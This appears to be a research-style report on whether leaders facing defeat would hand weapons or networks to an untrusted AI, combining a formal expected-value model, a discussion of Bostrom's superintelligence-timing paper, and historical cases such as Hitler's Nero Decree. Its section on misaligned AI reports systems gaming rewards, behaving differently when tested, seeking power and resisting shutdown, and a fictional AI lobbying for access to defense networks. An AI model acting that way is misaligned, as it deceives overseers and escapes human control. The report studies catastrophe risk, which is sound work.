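# Do Leaders Facing Ruin Still Care What Happens After Them?

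## Leaders facing ruin and what they may still value

Political leaders who expect to lose their power, their freedom or their lives if they are defeated have less reason than other people to avoid a dangerous gamble. Political scientists have studied such leaders for decades, mainly to explain why governments start wars they may well lose and prolong wars they are already losing. Artificial intelligence creates a new gamble of this kind. A leader close to defeat might have to choose between surrendering and giving an AI system control of weapons, computer networks or military command, without good reason to think the system will obey. The gamble might save the leader, or it might end in catastrophe for everyone, including the leader's own people.

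A doomed leader is one who expects that accepting defeat will bring death, prison, exile or permanent loss of power. Residual concern is whatever such a leader still values apart from personal survival and power. The AI gamble is the decision to give an untrusted AI system real power in the hope of escaping defeat, at some risk of a catastrophe for everyone. Would residual concern stop a doomed leader from taking this gamble?

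The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes it as an early case of automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and adds that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. By contrast, the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) lists statements by seven nuclear-armed states in favor of human control over nuclear weapons, though it lists none from Israel or North Korea. The seven governments have not agreed on definitions, and the major powers among them are not discussing how to enforce the principle. None of the seven was close to collapse when it made its statement.

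An AI could also propose the idea itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2016 essay in which Lukas Gloor imagined an AI sending its own source code to governments abroad, preferably those with "little to lose and a lot to gain". In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a fictional scenario from the US Marine Corps University, an American system begs for access to every defense network, arguing that only it can stop its Chinese counterpart. It gets that access, and the two systems then wreck virtually all advanced technology on Earth. The leaders in that story are persuaded by an old arms-race argument. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that people invite AI into decisions about war because the other side might be doing the same. A doomed leader would have less reason to reject that argument.

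### Gambling for resurrection

The term "gambling for resurrection", for a failing leader's long shot, goes back to Downs and Rocke (1994). Their paper, *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treats war as a principal-agent problem in which citizens leave foreign policy to a leader who knows more about it than they do. Citizens who cannot tell whether a war was a sound decision have to judge it partly by its results, and they may remove a leader who loses. That threat restrains a leader who is safe in office much more than one who is already on the way out, for whom a worse defeat brings little further punishment and a victory might mean staying in power. So the failing leader fights on or escalates despite poor odds. Prorok (2013) applied the same reasoning to civil wars and argued that leaders whom others hold responsible for the war have the strongest reason to prolong it when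 they are losing.

Later work showed that the gamble does not depend on what citizens know. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) presents a model in which everyone is fully informed. The outcome of a conflict for the leader's country is a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the leader stays in office if at least half of *n* supporters remain loyal. If each supporter stays loyal with probability *x*, the leader's chance of survival is roughly Φ[√*n*(*x* − ½)], where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

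Suppose a leader has 200 supporters and the war is heading for an outcome of 0.3. Settling at 0.3 gives the leader about a 0.2 percent chance of survival. A strategy with even odds of 0.6 and 0 has the same average outcome, so the country gains nothing on average, but the leader's chance of survival rises to about 46 percent. Goemans and Fey apply this to Germany in the winter of 1916–17, when its leaders launched unrestricted submarine warfare knowing that it would probably bring the United States into the war. The leaders needed a peace good enough to keep them in power and could not get one by ordinary means.

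The theory usually assumes that leaders care only about their own fate. Goemans and Fey assign a value of 1 to keeping office and 0 to losing it. They do this to simplify the mathematics, and they say in a note that letting leaders also care about the outcome of the conflict would not change the results much. But every gamble in their model has the same average outcome as the course the conflict is already on, so a leader who cares about the country's average prospects gives up nothing by gambling. The model also measures the outcome of the conflict on a scale from 0 to 1, which describes how two countries divide what they are fighting over. One side's loss is always the other's gain, so the scale cannot represent an outcome that destroys both. The AI gamble carries that risk, so what a leader values besides office matters much more here than in the standard theory.

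### What ruin leaves a leader to care about

Leaders know that losing office can have different consequences, although the simple model treats it as a single outcome. Goemans (2008) found in *Which Way Out?* that exile, jail or death followed about 8 percent of regular exits from office and 80 percent of irregular ones, such as coups.

A leader who loses office keeps nearly everything else and can write memoirs, groom a successor or try to come back. A leader who goes into exile also loses the country but keeps life, family and often a fortune. Krcmaric (2018), in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, calls exile a "golden parachute". Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines retired to Hawaii, Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera and Idi Amin of Uganda to a Saudi villa. Exile has become less dependable since 1998, when governments agreed to create the International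 Criminal Court and British police arrested Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet. Leaders who presided over mass atrocities have since been about six times less likely to go into exile. Some, like Libya's Muammar Gaddafi, held on until their enemies killed or captured them.

An imprisoned leader lives to see what becomes of the family and the country, and a trial gives both sides a chance to settle how the leader will be remembered. A leader facing execution has no personal future to protect, so only what outlasts them can still matter. If the victors are likely to kill the family too, the leader has a reason to fight on while the family is alive. Once the family is dead, the leader has lost an important tie to the future and may have only a country, a cause or a name left to protect.

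A ruling family can keep power even when its leader and some of his relatives are killed. *Which Khamenei family members were killed at start of war?* (Williams, 2026) reports that US and Israeli air strikes on February 28, 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of his relatives, including a daughter and a grandchild, and that his son Mojtaba replaced him about a week later. According to CNN, the clerics who chose Mojtaba were "turning the Islamic Republic into a dynasty".

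Caring about family is therefore different from caring about dynasty, though people often confuse the two. A president who will resign only once his children are safely over the border is acting out of concern for particular people. A leader who cares about dynasty wants his line to go on ruling, as it did in Iran. These aims can conflict, since the surest way to save a son may be to give up his claim to power.

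The nation means the country and its people, whoever governs them. A commander who surrenders while the capital is still standing, so that its inhabitants have homes to return to, puts the nation first. Ideology is a cause that the leader wants to outlive the regime. A revolutionary who expects a firing squad might serve that cause by spending the last free week getting the movement's younger organizers out of the country. Reputation is what later generations will think of the leader, and a ruler who burns the files on a massacre before the enemy arrives evidently still cares about it. Concern for reputation is part of a wider legacy motive, the wish to be remembered well or to have a lasting effect after one's death. Some leaders may also care about humanity at large, but a leader can hold any of these five concerns without caring about strangers at all.

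Caring about what happens after them can restrain leaders facing ruin, but it can also lead them to gamble. A leader who believes the enemy will exterminate the nation has a patriotic reason to gamble, and one who wants above all to leave a mark on history may prefer a spectacular end to a quiet surrender. Whether a concern holds leaders back depends on what they think defeat and the gamble would each do to the thing they care about.

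### Indifference and spite

Some doomed leaders may be indifferent, giving no weight to what happens to others after their own ruin. The French saying *après moi, le déluge* ("after me, the flood"), traditionally attributed to Louis XV or his mistress Madame de Pompadour, expresses this attitude. Spite is a willingness to harm others without any gain to oneself, or when doing so also harms oneself.

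An anecdote about the emperor Nero contrasts the two attitudes. In *The Life of Nero, 38*, Suetonius says that when someone quoted the line "When I am dead, be earth consumed by fire", Nero answered, "Nay, rather while I live." Suetonius was a hostile biographer writing some fifty years after Nero's death, and he uses the exchange to introduce the charge that Nero burned Rome. He calls Nero's displeasure at the ugly old buildings a pretext, but he also gives a motive that is hardly spiteful, which is that Nero wanted the land where some granaries stood.

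*A Computational Model of Non-optimal Suspiciousness in the Minnesota Trust Game* defines spite as taking a loss to make sure that a partner also loses. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) showed that in several supposed cases of spite in evolutionary theory, the harm eventually benefits the one who inflicts it, so they class it as selfish. The same distinction applies to rulers. An army that blows up bridges to slow its pursuers is not acting from spite, and even Hitler's orders of March 1945 to destroy Germany's own infrastructure need to be checked for a military purpose before anyone attributes them to hatred.

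True spite is rare among animals but "surprisingly common in humans", according to *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*. People ordinarily hold back from spite partly because they would lose something themselves, but a doomed leader has little left to lose.

An indifferent leader takes the AI gamble only if it improves his or her own prospects, so a credible offer of safe, comfortable exile might be enough to prevent it. A spiteful leader might take it even with no hope of rescue, because the prospect of catastrophe would be attractive.

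### Misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its users did not intend and would reject. Developers can build one by accident because they do not write out the goals of a modern AI system line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central method of training, they reward the system for behavior they want, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they care about, and capable systems often find unintended ways of earning it. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can also produce the same good behavior during training, so a developer who sees a system behave well does not know why. The system may behave quite differently in a new situation, such as suddenly gaining control of an army.

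Testing is of limited help because leading AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. A system could also be dangerous without malice. Rendall and colleagues repeat Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam. A system far more capable than people might similarly take resources they need. It would also have reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it could achieve almost nothing once it was off.

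How likely this is remains disputed. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Milder failures have already happened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) lists recent loss-of-control incidents, including one from July 2026 that arose while OpenAI was evaluating a model and affected another AI company, Hugging Face.

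Kempkey and colleagues argue that war could make leaders deploy such systems hastily and give them more information, power and autonomy than they would in peacetime. They note that this assumes leaders see misalignment as a smaller danger than losing. War could also make leaders more cautious, because an unreliable weapon can cause the defeat they fear. That reason for caution is weak for a doomed leader who cares only about personal survival, and for whom execution by the enemy and death in an AI catastrophe are much the same.

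### Defeat and catastrophe

Leaders who still care what happens after them have reason to see ordinary defeat as very different from a catastrophe that kills everyone or puts an AI system permanently in control. An ordinary defeat usually destroys the leader but spares most of what the leader cares about. Marcos died in exile, and in 2022 the Philippines elected his son president. Defeated countries rebuild, beaten ideologies keep followers, and historians keep debating leaders' reputations, sometimes in the loser's favor. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no heirs, no country and nobody to remember the leader. If people survived under the permanent control of an AI system, the leader's children might live, but they could not inherit power, and no nation would govern itself.

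*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) observes that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. But a ruler's interests can differ from the state's, most of all when the ruler expects to be executed. Concern for a grandchild also gives a ruler reason to hold back only if the ruler believes in the danger, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction.

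No one has yet observed a leader making this exact choice, and Kempkey and colleagues find little direct evidence on how conflict affects the risk of losing control of AI. The other evidence is indirect. Researchers can use a formal model to calculate how much a leader would have to care to refuse. Historians have recorded that some rulers ordered destruction as they fell and others held back, and political scientists have gathered statistics on rulers' families, their fear of removal and their concern for their own image. Philosophers and psychologists have asked ordinary people how much they care about the world after their death, and experimenters have studied how players treat one another when a game is about to end. But most of the rulers had no means of killing everyone, and the people in the experiments were not facing execution.

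## A model of how much a leader must care to refuse the gamble

A small expected-value model shows how much a leader would have to care about what happens after him to refuse the AI gamble. The model is an illustration made for this report, not a published result, and nobody has measured its quantities in a real leader. The factors that raise or lower the thresholds therefore matter more than their exact values.

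### The inequality

Take a president who expects the enemy to capture his capital within a month and execute him. He can surrender, or he can give an untrusted AI system control of what is left of his armed forces. Four values describe what he wants:

- *S* is the value he puts on his own survival.
- *R* is the value he puts on everything that will survive his defeat, such as his grandchildren, the country or his good name.
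- *G* is the extra value those same things would have for him if he won. A party that stays in government is worth more to him than one that goes underground.
- *K* is any satisfaction he would take in others perishing with him. For a leader without spite it is zero.

The gamble saves him with probability *p* and causes a catastrophe with probability *r*. Otherwise, he suffers the ordinary defeat he was already facing.

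Surrender is worth *R* to him, since he dies and the rest goes on. A successful gamble is worth *S* + *R* + *G*. A catastrophe destroys everything in *R* and leaves only *K*, and a failed gamble is worth *R* again. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the gamble an expected value of

*p*(*S* + *R* + *G*) + *rK* + (1 − *p* − *r*)*R*.

Collecting the terms in *R* turns this into *R* + *p*(*S* + *G*) − *r*(*R* − *K*). Surrender is worth *R*, so he gambles when

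*p*(*S* + *G*) > *r*(*R* − *K*).

The left side is the leader's expected gain, for himself and his cause, and the right side is the destruction he can expect to cause, minus any pleasure he takes in it.

### How much concern is enough

Only the relative sizes of the four values matter, so we can set *S*, the value he puts on his own life, at 1 and express the other three as multiples of it. The table gives the value *R* must exceed for him to refuse a gamble with a 30 percent chance of saving him.

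| Chance of catastrophe (*r*) | *G* | *K* | He refuses only if *R* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A leader with an *R* above 1 would die to save what he cares about from certain destruction. A president with an *R* of 2 would therefore lay down his life for his country, but he would still take a gamble with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, because surrender means his certain death and the gamble only might destroy the country. To refuse, he would need an *R* above 3, meaning he would die to spare the country a one-in-three chance of destruction. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15 percent risk for a state racing to superintelligence, which lowers the threshold to 2.

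As the danger falls, a leader must care more about what he leaves behind to refuse the gamble. This is reasonable from his point of view, but it should alarm everyone else. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, and only a leader who values what he leaves behind at more than thirty times his own life would refuse to take it.

Ambition for a cause (*G*) and spite (*K*) both raise the threshold, since a leader refuses only if *R* exceeds *p*(*S* + *G*)/*r* + *K*. Each unit of *K* adds one to the threshold whatever the odds. Each unit of *G* adds *p*/*r*, which, if *p* is 30 percent, is 3 when the risk is 10 percent and 30 when it is 1 percent. So when catastrophe looks unlikely, ambition for a cause makes a leader harder to restrain than equally strong spite does. But if *K* exceeds *R*, he gambles even if *p* is zero, because the threshold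 is never below *K*.

Researchers who study AI races have used a similar quantity. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to drop safety precautions to move faster. They assigned a value of 1 to a team's own success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − *e* to a rival's success, where *e* stands for enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives the example of an enmity of 0.4, at which a rival's victory is 40 percent as bad as disaster. An enmity of 1 corresponds to a leader who values nothing that would survive defeat. Above 1, a team would prefer disaster to a rival's success, a case that Armstrong and colleagues mention but leave aside.

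With this rescaling, the leader gambles if his enmity exceeds *r*/(*p* + *r*). If the chance of rescue, *p*, is 30 percent and the chance of catastrophe, *r*, is 10 percent, the threshold is 0.25, so a leader with an enmity of 0.4 gambles.

In the race model, enmity also changes how dangerous the competition becomes. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, and differences in skill can count for at most half as much as dropping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues' formula then gives a 75 percent chance of disaster at an enmity of 1, 50 percent at 0.5 and zero at 0.25. The teams choose how much risk to run, and a doomed leader could do the same by handing over only part of his forces.

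Suppose giving the AI his cyber units offers a 15 percent chance of rescue at a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, and giving it everything offers the original 30 and 10 percent. A leader with an *R* of 10 accepts the first option and refuses the second, because the extra 15 points of chance of rescue come with 9 more points of risk. Strong concern might therefore lead to a limited handover instead of a refusal. The handover might not stay limited, since a misaligned system with some power would have reason to take more.

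### Caring about something and expecting it to survive

*R* combines two things that are easy to confuse. One is how much the leader cares about something, and the other is whether he expects it to survive his defeat. To separate them, let *V* be the value he puts on the nation and *d* the chance he thinks it has of surviving if he loses. If victory would make the nation safe, then *R* is *dV* and *G* is the remainder, (1 − *d*)*V*. Putting these into the inequality (with *K* at zero) and rearranging, he gambles when

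*pS* > *V*[*d*(*p* + *r*) − *p*].

The bracket is positive only if *d* is greater than *p*/(*p* + *r*), which is 75 percent at the usual odds. In that case, caring more about the nation makes the leader more likely to refuse the gamble. If *d* is below that level, caring more makes him more likely to gamble, and no amount of caring will make him refuse.

Two presidents might both value the nation at ten times their own lives. The first expects a harsh occupation followed by elections and is sure the nation will survive, so he refuses the gamble. The second thinks there is an even chance that the enemy will exterminate his people, so he gambles, and would even if he put no value on his own life. An observer who knew only how much each man loved his country could not predict which one would gamble. A leader who equates the nation's fate with his own, as Hitler did, sets *d* at zero and has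 reasons to gamble and none to refuse.

Some concerns are more prone to this reversal than others. Defeat usually ends a dynasty, so a wish to keep the family in power mostly adds to *G*. A wish to keep the children alive adds to *R* if the victors are likely to spare them. The victors can strengthen that belief with a credible promise not to harm the family, which requires little of them and moves part of what the leader values from *G* to *R*.

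Concern for humanity can also become a reason to gamble, even though humanity has outlasted every ruler so far. This can happen if the leader believes that the enemy, after winning, will release a dangerous AI of its own, and that only his victory would prevent it. At the usual odds, concern for humanity favors the gamble once he puts the chance of a catastrophe from the enemy's system above 25 percent. His belief about the enemy has this effect even if it is wrong, and it would be hard to check during a war.

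A leader can also think that survival under the enemy would be worse than extinction, which makes *R* negative. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that reasoning like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. Someone who took the slogan literally would gamble at any odds, perhaps out of what he regards as love for his people. A spiteful leader would do the same, since only the difference *R* − *K* enters the inequality.

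### Mistakes about the risk

Even very strong concern gives little protection if the leader underestimates the danger. A president with an *R* of 10 and no particular ambition or spite refuses whenever he believes the chance of catastrophe is above 3 percent. If the true chance is 10 percent but his advisers tell him it is 1 percent, he gambles, and his concern for the country makes no difference. Overestimating the chance of rescue has the same effect, because only the ratio of *p* to *r* matters. A leader whose life depends on the plan has a motive to make both errors.

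The chance that someone makes a mistake also grows with the number of leaders. Rendall and colleagues point out that people trying to act responsibly are still likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone. If ten doomed leaders over the coming decades all have an *R* of 10, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of realizing that the risk is above 3 percent, the probability that all ten refuse is about 35 percent.

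### If surrender might be survivable

So far surrender has meant certain death. Often it doesn't, and the possibility of exile or a prison sentence changes the calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the leader survives if he refuses to gamble, and assume for the moment that he has the same chance if he gambles and fails. Ordinary defeat is now worth *R* + *qS* to him. Victory adds only the part of his survival that was in doubt, (1 − *q*)*S*, and a catastrophe costs him his chance of survival along with everything else. So he gambles when

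*p*[(1 − *q*)*S* + *G*] > *r*[*R* + *qS* − *K*].

If a leader has an even chance of surviving defeat, the threshold for *R* falls from 3 to 1 at the usual odds. An indifferent leader, with *R*, *G* and *K* all at zero, refuses the gamble once his chance of surviving defeat passes 75 percent. An offer of exile is unlikely to provide that much assurance when the enemy has strong reasons to break it.

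The leader needs to care much less to refuse the gamble if the offer lapses as soon as he turns to the AI. A failed gamble then means death, and the condition for gambling becomes *p*(*S* + *G*) > *r*(*R* − *K*) + *qS*. The indifferent leader has a 30 percent chance of living through the gamble, so he refuses once *q*, his chance of living through surrender, is above 30 percent. Even a spiteful leader who cares about nothing he would leave behind, and who would enjoy the catastrophe as much as his own survival (*K* = 1), refuses once *q* passes 40 percent. When he expected the same terms after a failed gamble, he would have refused only if surrender made his survival certain. This assumes he believes the enemy would keep the promise and notice the breach in time.

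### Bostrom's calculation for people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when humanity should launch an AI far more capable than people, counting almost nothing except the remaining lives of the people making the choice. He takes what philosophers call a person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist, and leaves possible future generations for later work. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and likens the decision to choosing dangerous surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will die within decades if nothing changes.

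His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, which works out at a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching carries a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it lengthens life expectancy as long as

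(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. That threshold depends heavily on how much success would raise life expectancy. If the increase were only from 40 years to 60, the threshold would be 33 percent.

The inequality with *q* gives the 97 percent when *R*, *G* and *K* are zero, *S* is the full 1,400 years, *q* is the 40 years people already have as a share of *S*, and the gamble ends in either success or catastrophe. A doomed leader who reasons this way has even less to lose than the average person. He might expect to hang within a year, while victory would give him twenty more ordinary years. A gamble that had to end in rescue or extinction would then lengthen his life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 95 percent, even without new medicine.

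Bostrom also considers waiting while researchers make the system safer, and how long a person should wait depends heavily on how long they have left. Suppose a system starts with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that risk falls by a fifth each year. By his formula, people with 40 years left should wait about seven years, until the risk is down to roughly 10 percent. Someone with one year left should launch at once, and the same holds for any starting risk up to about 82 percent. A president whose capital is about to fall also has no time to wait for a safer system.

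He also allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them immediately. In the simple choice between 40 years and 1,400, the degree of caution he takes from health economics lowers the limit only from 97 to about 93 percent. The same caution would restrain a leader with no years left to lose even less.

Critics objected that real people want more than a long life. They also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that the analysis leaves out his concern for future generations. He also faults the paper for ignoring consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a step.

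This objection barely changes the result if concern for posterity is mild, as the table above also shows. Suppose a person values the continuation of the world after their own death as much as *W* extra years of life. Refusing is then worth 40 + *W*, success is worth 1,400 + *W*, and the highest risk worth taking is 1,360/(1,400 + *W*). That limit is 91 percent if *W* is 100 years, 49 percent if the person values the world's future as much as the entire 1,400-year life, and 10 percent if *W* is about 12,200 years.

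Bostrom thinks the effects of love for relatives roughly cancel out. An old man with a beloved grandchild might prefer a later launch than he would choose for himself, but young people who love their parents might prefer an earlier one. That is plausible for a whole population but not for a doomed leader, who is usually much closer to death than the people he loves. Most of his family can expect to outlive his defeat if the victors spare them, so concern for them is mostly a reason to refuse the gamble.

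Bostrom writes in a note that the chance that everyone dies can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This makes a 97 percent chance of extinction equivalent to the certain death of 97 percent of people. That equivalence is another gap in the model, because in the second case about 240 million people would survive to have children and rebuild. Anyone who cares even slightly about what comes later should prefer that outcome, terrible as it is.

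He replied to his critics that the model doesn't show a 97 percent risk to be acceptable, only that launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to that level, given the stated assumptions. He added that he sees the person-affecting view as only one part of a more complicated ethics. The paper says that no policy follows from the analysis alone. Häggström regards such disclaimers as a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion. The arithmetic is sound, though, and the calculation fairly describes how an indifferent leader would reason.

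### What the inequality leaves out

The model assumes a leader who weighs probabilities, and many people under extreme stress don't. Nobody could give him a reliable figure for *r* either, because there is no record of past AI gambles to estimate it from. He might instead act on a vivid image of his own hanging, or on a general's confident tone.

A leader might also refuse to trade some values at all. Häggström suspects that the average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse would be worth a thousand-year life, would reject the question rather than name even 1 percent. He has no survey data for this, but the attitude is familiar. A leader who held it about human extinction would refuse the gamble even at odds that are excellent according to the inequality. But a leader who has sworn never to surrender may refuse to trade away that vow instead, and take the gamble even when the odds are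 terrible.

A leader also has less reason to refuse the gamble if he believes the AI would probably spare people even in a catastrophe, just as he does if he believes it would probably obey him. Bostrom notes that it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. If the leader thinks his grandchildren would live on under the AI's control, and that this would preserve half of what he values, the *R* he needs in order to refuse doubles from 3 to 6.

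Finally, the model keeps the four values fixed while the leader decides, but they may change as defeat approaches. A leader who comes to blame his own people for losing the war may care less about what happens to them, and may begin to want them to suffer for it.

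## Historical cases of leaders who chose destruction

Adolf Hitler is the best-known example of a leader who blamed his own people for losing a war and apparently wanted them to suffer for it. Francisco Solano López of Paraguay fought on until Brazilian soldiers killed him in 1870. Fidel Castro in effect asked the Soviet Union in 1962 to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if American troops invaded Cuba. Saddam Hussein's army set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991. All four leaders chose or proposed destruction, so we can't infer from them how common that choice is. Other rulers facing defeat, such as Emperor Hirohito of Japan, surrendered.

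The same destructive act can have quite different motives. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the leader believe he was doomed? A ruler who still expects to win, or to get acceptable terms, is taking an ordinary risk, however reckless it looks afterwards.
2. Did he have the means to do worse? If he left a more terrible weapon unused, something held him back, though it need not have been concern for anyone.
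3. What do private records say of his motive? Leaders write speeches and published orders for an audience. Letters, minutes and recordings are better evidence, unless whoever kept them had a reason to shade the story.
4. What else explains the act? A military purpose may be enough to account for it.

### Hitler's order of March 1945

By the middle of March 1945, American troops had captured a bridge over the Rhine and Germany's last offensive, in Hungary, had failed. Hitler seems to have understood that the war was lost. In a transcript from the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, a defense lawyer says General Alfred Jodl had testified that Hitler and the men around him knew the situation was hopeless. On March 18, Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, sent Hitler a memorandum predicting Germany's final collapse within four to eight weeks. Speer argued that the leadership had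 a duty to preserve some basis of life for the population, however primitive. The next day, Hitler issued what historians call the Nero Decree.

*Hitler's “Scorched Earth” Decree (Nero Decree)* (Hitler and Speer, 1945) contains the text of the order and parts of a letter that Speer wrote in response. Hitler ordered the destruction of all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations in Germany that the enemy might use. The army was to destroy military objects, including bridges and railways, and the Gauleiter, the Nazi Party's regional bosses, were to destroy industry. His military reason was to "inflict lasting damage on the striking power of the enemy". He also argued that sparing anything for later use was pointless, because the enemy would leave only scorched earth when German troops drove them out.

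That last argument makes no sense for a man who knew the war was lost. The orders that followed also went well beyond what was needed to slow an army. Speer told the court that they covered waterworks, gasworks, and stores of food and clothing, as well as every bridge, locomotive and ship. Other orders would have sent the people of threatened areas into the middle of the country on foot, with no food arranged for them.

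Speer's letter to Hitler of March 29 is evidence of Hitler's private motive. In it, Speer repeated what he had heard Hitler say on the evening of March 18. Hitler had reportedly said that if the war was lost, the nation was lost too, so there was no need to consider what the people would require for even a primitive existence. That is indifference by the definitions used here. But he had reportedly added that it was "better to destroy even these things", which is closer to spite. He reportedly said that the Germans had proved the weaker nation, that the future belonged to the stronger one in the east, and that the survivors would be inferior because the good had already died.

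Those remarks reflect ideology as well as bitterness. Hitler had long believed that nations fight for survival and that the weak deserve to perish, so he may have thought he was being consistent. CASSIS's *Prof. Dr. Ulrich Schlie on Hitler's “Nero Order” of 19 March 1945* (2025) summarizes an article in which Schlie, a historian, attributes the order to fanaticism, a loss of touch with reality and Hitler's habit of equating his own fate with that of the German people.

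Nearly all the evidence about what Hitler said that evening comes from Speer, who had strong reasons to tell the story this way. He testified in June 1946 while on trial for war crimes, and the more Hitler had wanted to destroy Germany, the better Speer looked for having tried to save it. The National WWII Museum's *Sealing the Third Reich's Downfall* warns against making Speer a hero, since he had served Hitler faithfully for years and was deeply involved in the exploitation of slave labor.

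The letter is better evidence than the testimony. Speer dated it eleven days after the conversation, when Hitler was alive and could have contradicted him, and he qualified his account with "unless I have misunderstood you". But Speer testified that Hitler refused to accept the letter, so nobody knows whether Hitler would have recognized the words as his own. Speer also said that Hitler had talked the same way in 1944, and he named Baldur von Schirach, the former head of the Hitler Youth and a fellow defendant, as a witness.

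The German federal archives hold later amendments to the order with handwritten corrections by both Hitler and Speer, so the evidence for the order does not depend on Speer's word. It seems safe to say that Hitler ordered the destruction, and he very likely no longer cared what it would do to the population. It is plausible that he wanted to punish the Germans, but the evidence for that comes mostly from Speer.

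### How Speer and others obstructed the order

Speer had begun to obstruct the demolitions before Hitler signed the decree. In February he stopped the production and supply of industrial explosives. After March 19 he had explosives in the Ruhr thrown down mine shafts and issued machine pistols to the most important plants so that their staff could hold off demolition squads. He admitted to the court that his account of arming the plants sounded exaggerated. He also talked local officials out of most of the evacuations. A senior official in the party chancellery held up the evacuation orders before they reached the Gauleiter.

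At the end of March, Hitler demanded that Speer declare that the war was not lost. Speer refused and wrote him a letter. When Hitler would not take it, Speer assured him of his continued support, and Hitler gave him back control over how the destruction was carried out. Speer promptly reissued his old instructions for protecting industry and did not show them to Hitler, although Hitler's new order required him to.

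According to The National WWII Museum, Hitler realized that Speer would almost certainly obstruct the decree but gave way anyway. The museum quotes the historian Ian Kershaw, who calls this the first obvious sign that Hitler's authority was waning. It also makes Hitler's motive harder to judge. If he had been set on destroying his country, he would hardly have given the job to the one minister who had just told him that the war was lost, unless he could no longer enforce the order or no longer cared much about it.

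Speer had less success with bridges, which had an obvious military use. He testified that on March 18 Hitler had eight officers shot for failing in their duty over the demolition of a bridge, and announced it in the armed forces bulletin as a warning. The orders to blow up bridges stayed in force, and Speer told the court that the results were still visible all over Germany, Austria and Poland. In April he issued six orders in a general's name to spare important railway lines. He had no authority to do so, but thought the orders would at least add to the confusion.

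### Why Hitler did not use nerve agents

Hitler also had tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than the gases of the First World War, but he never used it. Germany had produced roughly 12,000 tons, and the Allies had nothing comparable. Historians have offered several explanations for his decision.

One explanation for why Hitler never used nerve agents is deterrence. German experts thought the Allies had probably discovered them too, and Allied bombers could in any case have dropped older gases on German cities. Speer said under cross-examination that sensible army officers considered gas warfare insane for this reason. Another explanation is that Germany lost the means. By 1945 its air force could deliver very little, and in February the Red Army overran the main tabun factory, at Dyhernfurth in Silesia. A third explanation, that Hitler hated gas because he had suffered from it as a soldier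 in 1918, is popular but hard to believe, since his regime was murdering people in gas chambers.

Officers may also have refused to cooperate. Speer testified that in February 1945 the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, urged Hitler to withdraw from the Geneva Convention so that Germany could fight unbound by any international agreement. Hitler had already approved the idea, but military leaders resisted and it was never carried out. Speer's account is secondhand, since he heard it from Goebbels's deputy.

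Deterrence explains the earlier years of the war well. It explains March and April 1945 much less well, at least if Speer reported Hitler correctly, because Hitler no longer cared whether the people who would suffer the retaliation survived. The loss of factories and aircraft, together with officers' unwillingness, explains those last weeks more convincingly than any restraint on Hitler's part.

### López and the destruction of Paraguay

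Paraguay's president, Francisco Solano López, attacked Brazil in 1864 and then Argentina, and he kept fighting for more than five years while his country fell apart. Older histories generally portray him as a psychopath. In *Logics of War*, a study of why a few wars become much more destructive than the rest, Weisiger (2013) argues that López had understandable reasons for starting the war and that his enemies did much to prolong it.

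López did not think he was doomed when he started the war. Paraguay had the best army in the region, and a powerful Argentine governor, Justo José de Urquiza, had apparently promised to help him. But López thought his country was in danger. Paraguay had kept its independence by playing its two large neighbors off against each other, and now they were cooperating. Uruguay helped keep open Paraguay's only route to the sea, and when Brazil intervened there, López took it as a step towards annexing both countries. He told an adviser that if war with Brazil didn't come now, it would come at a worse time.

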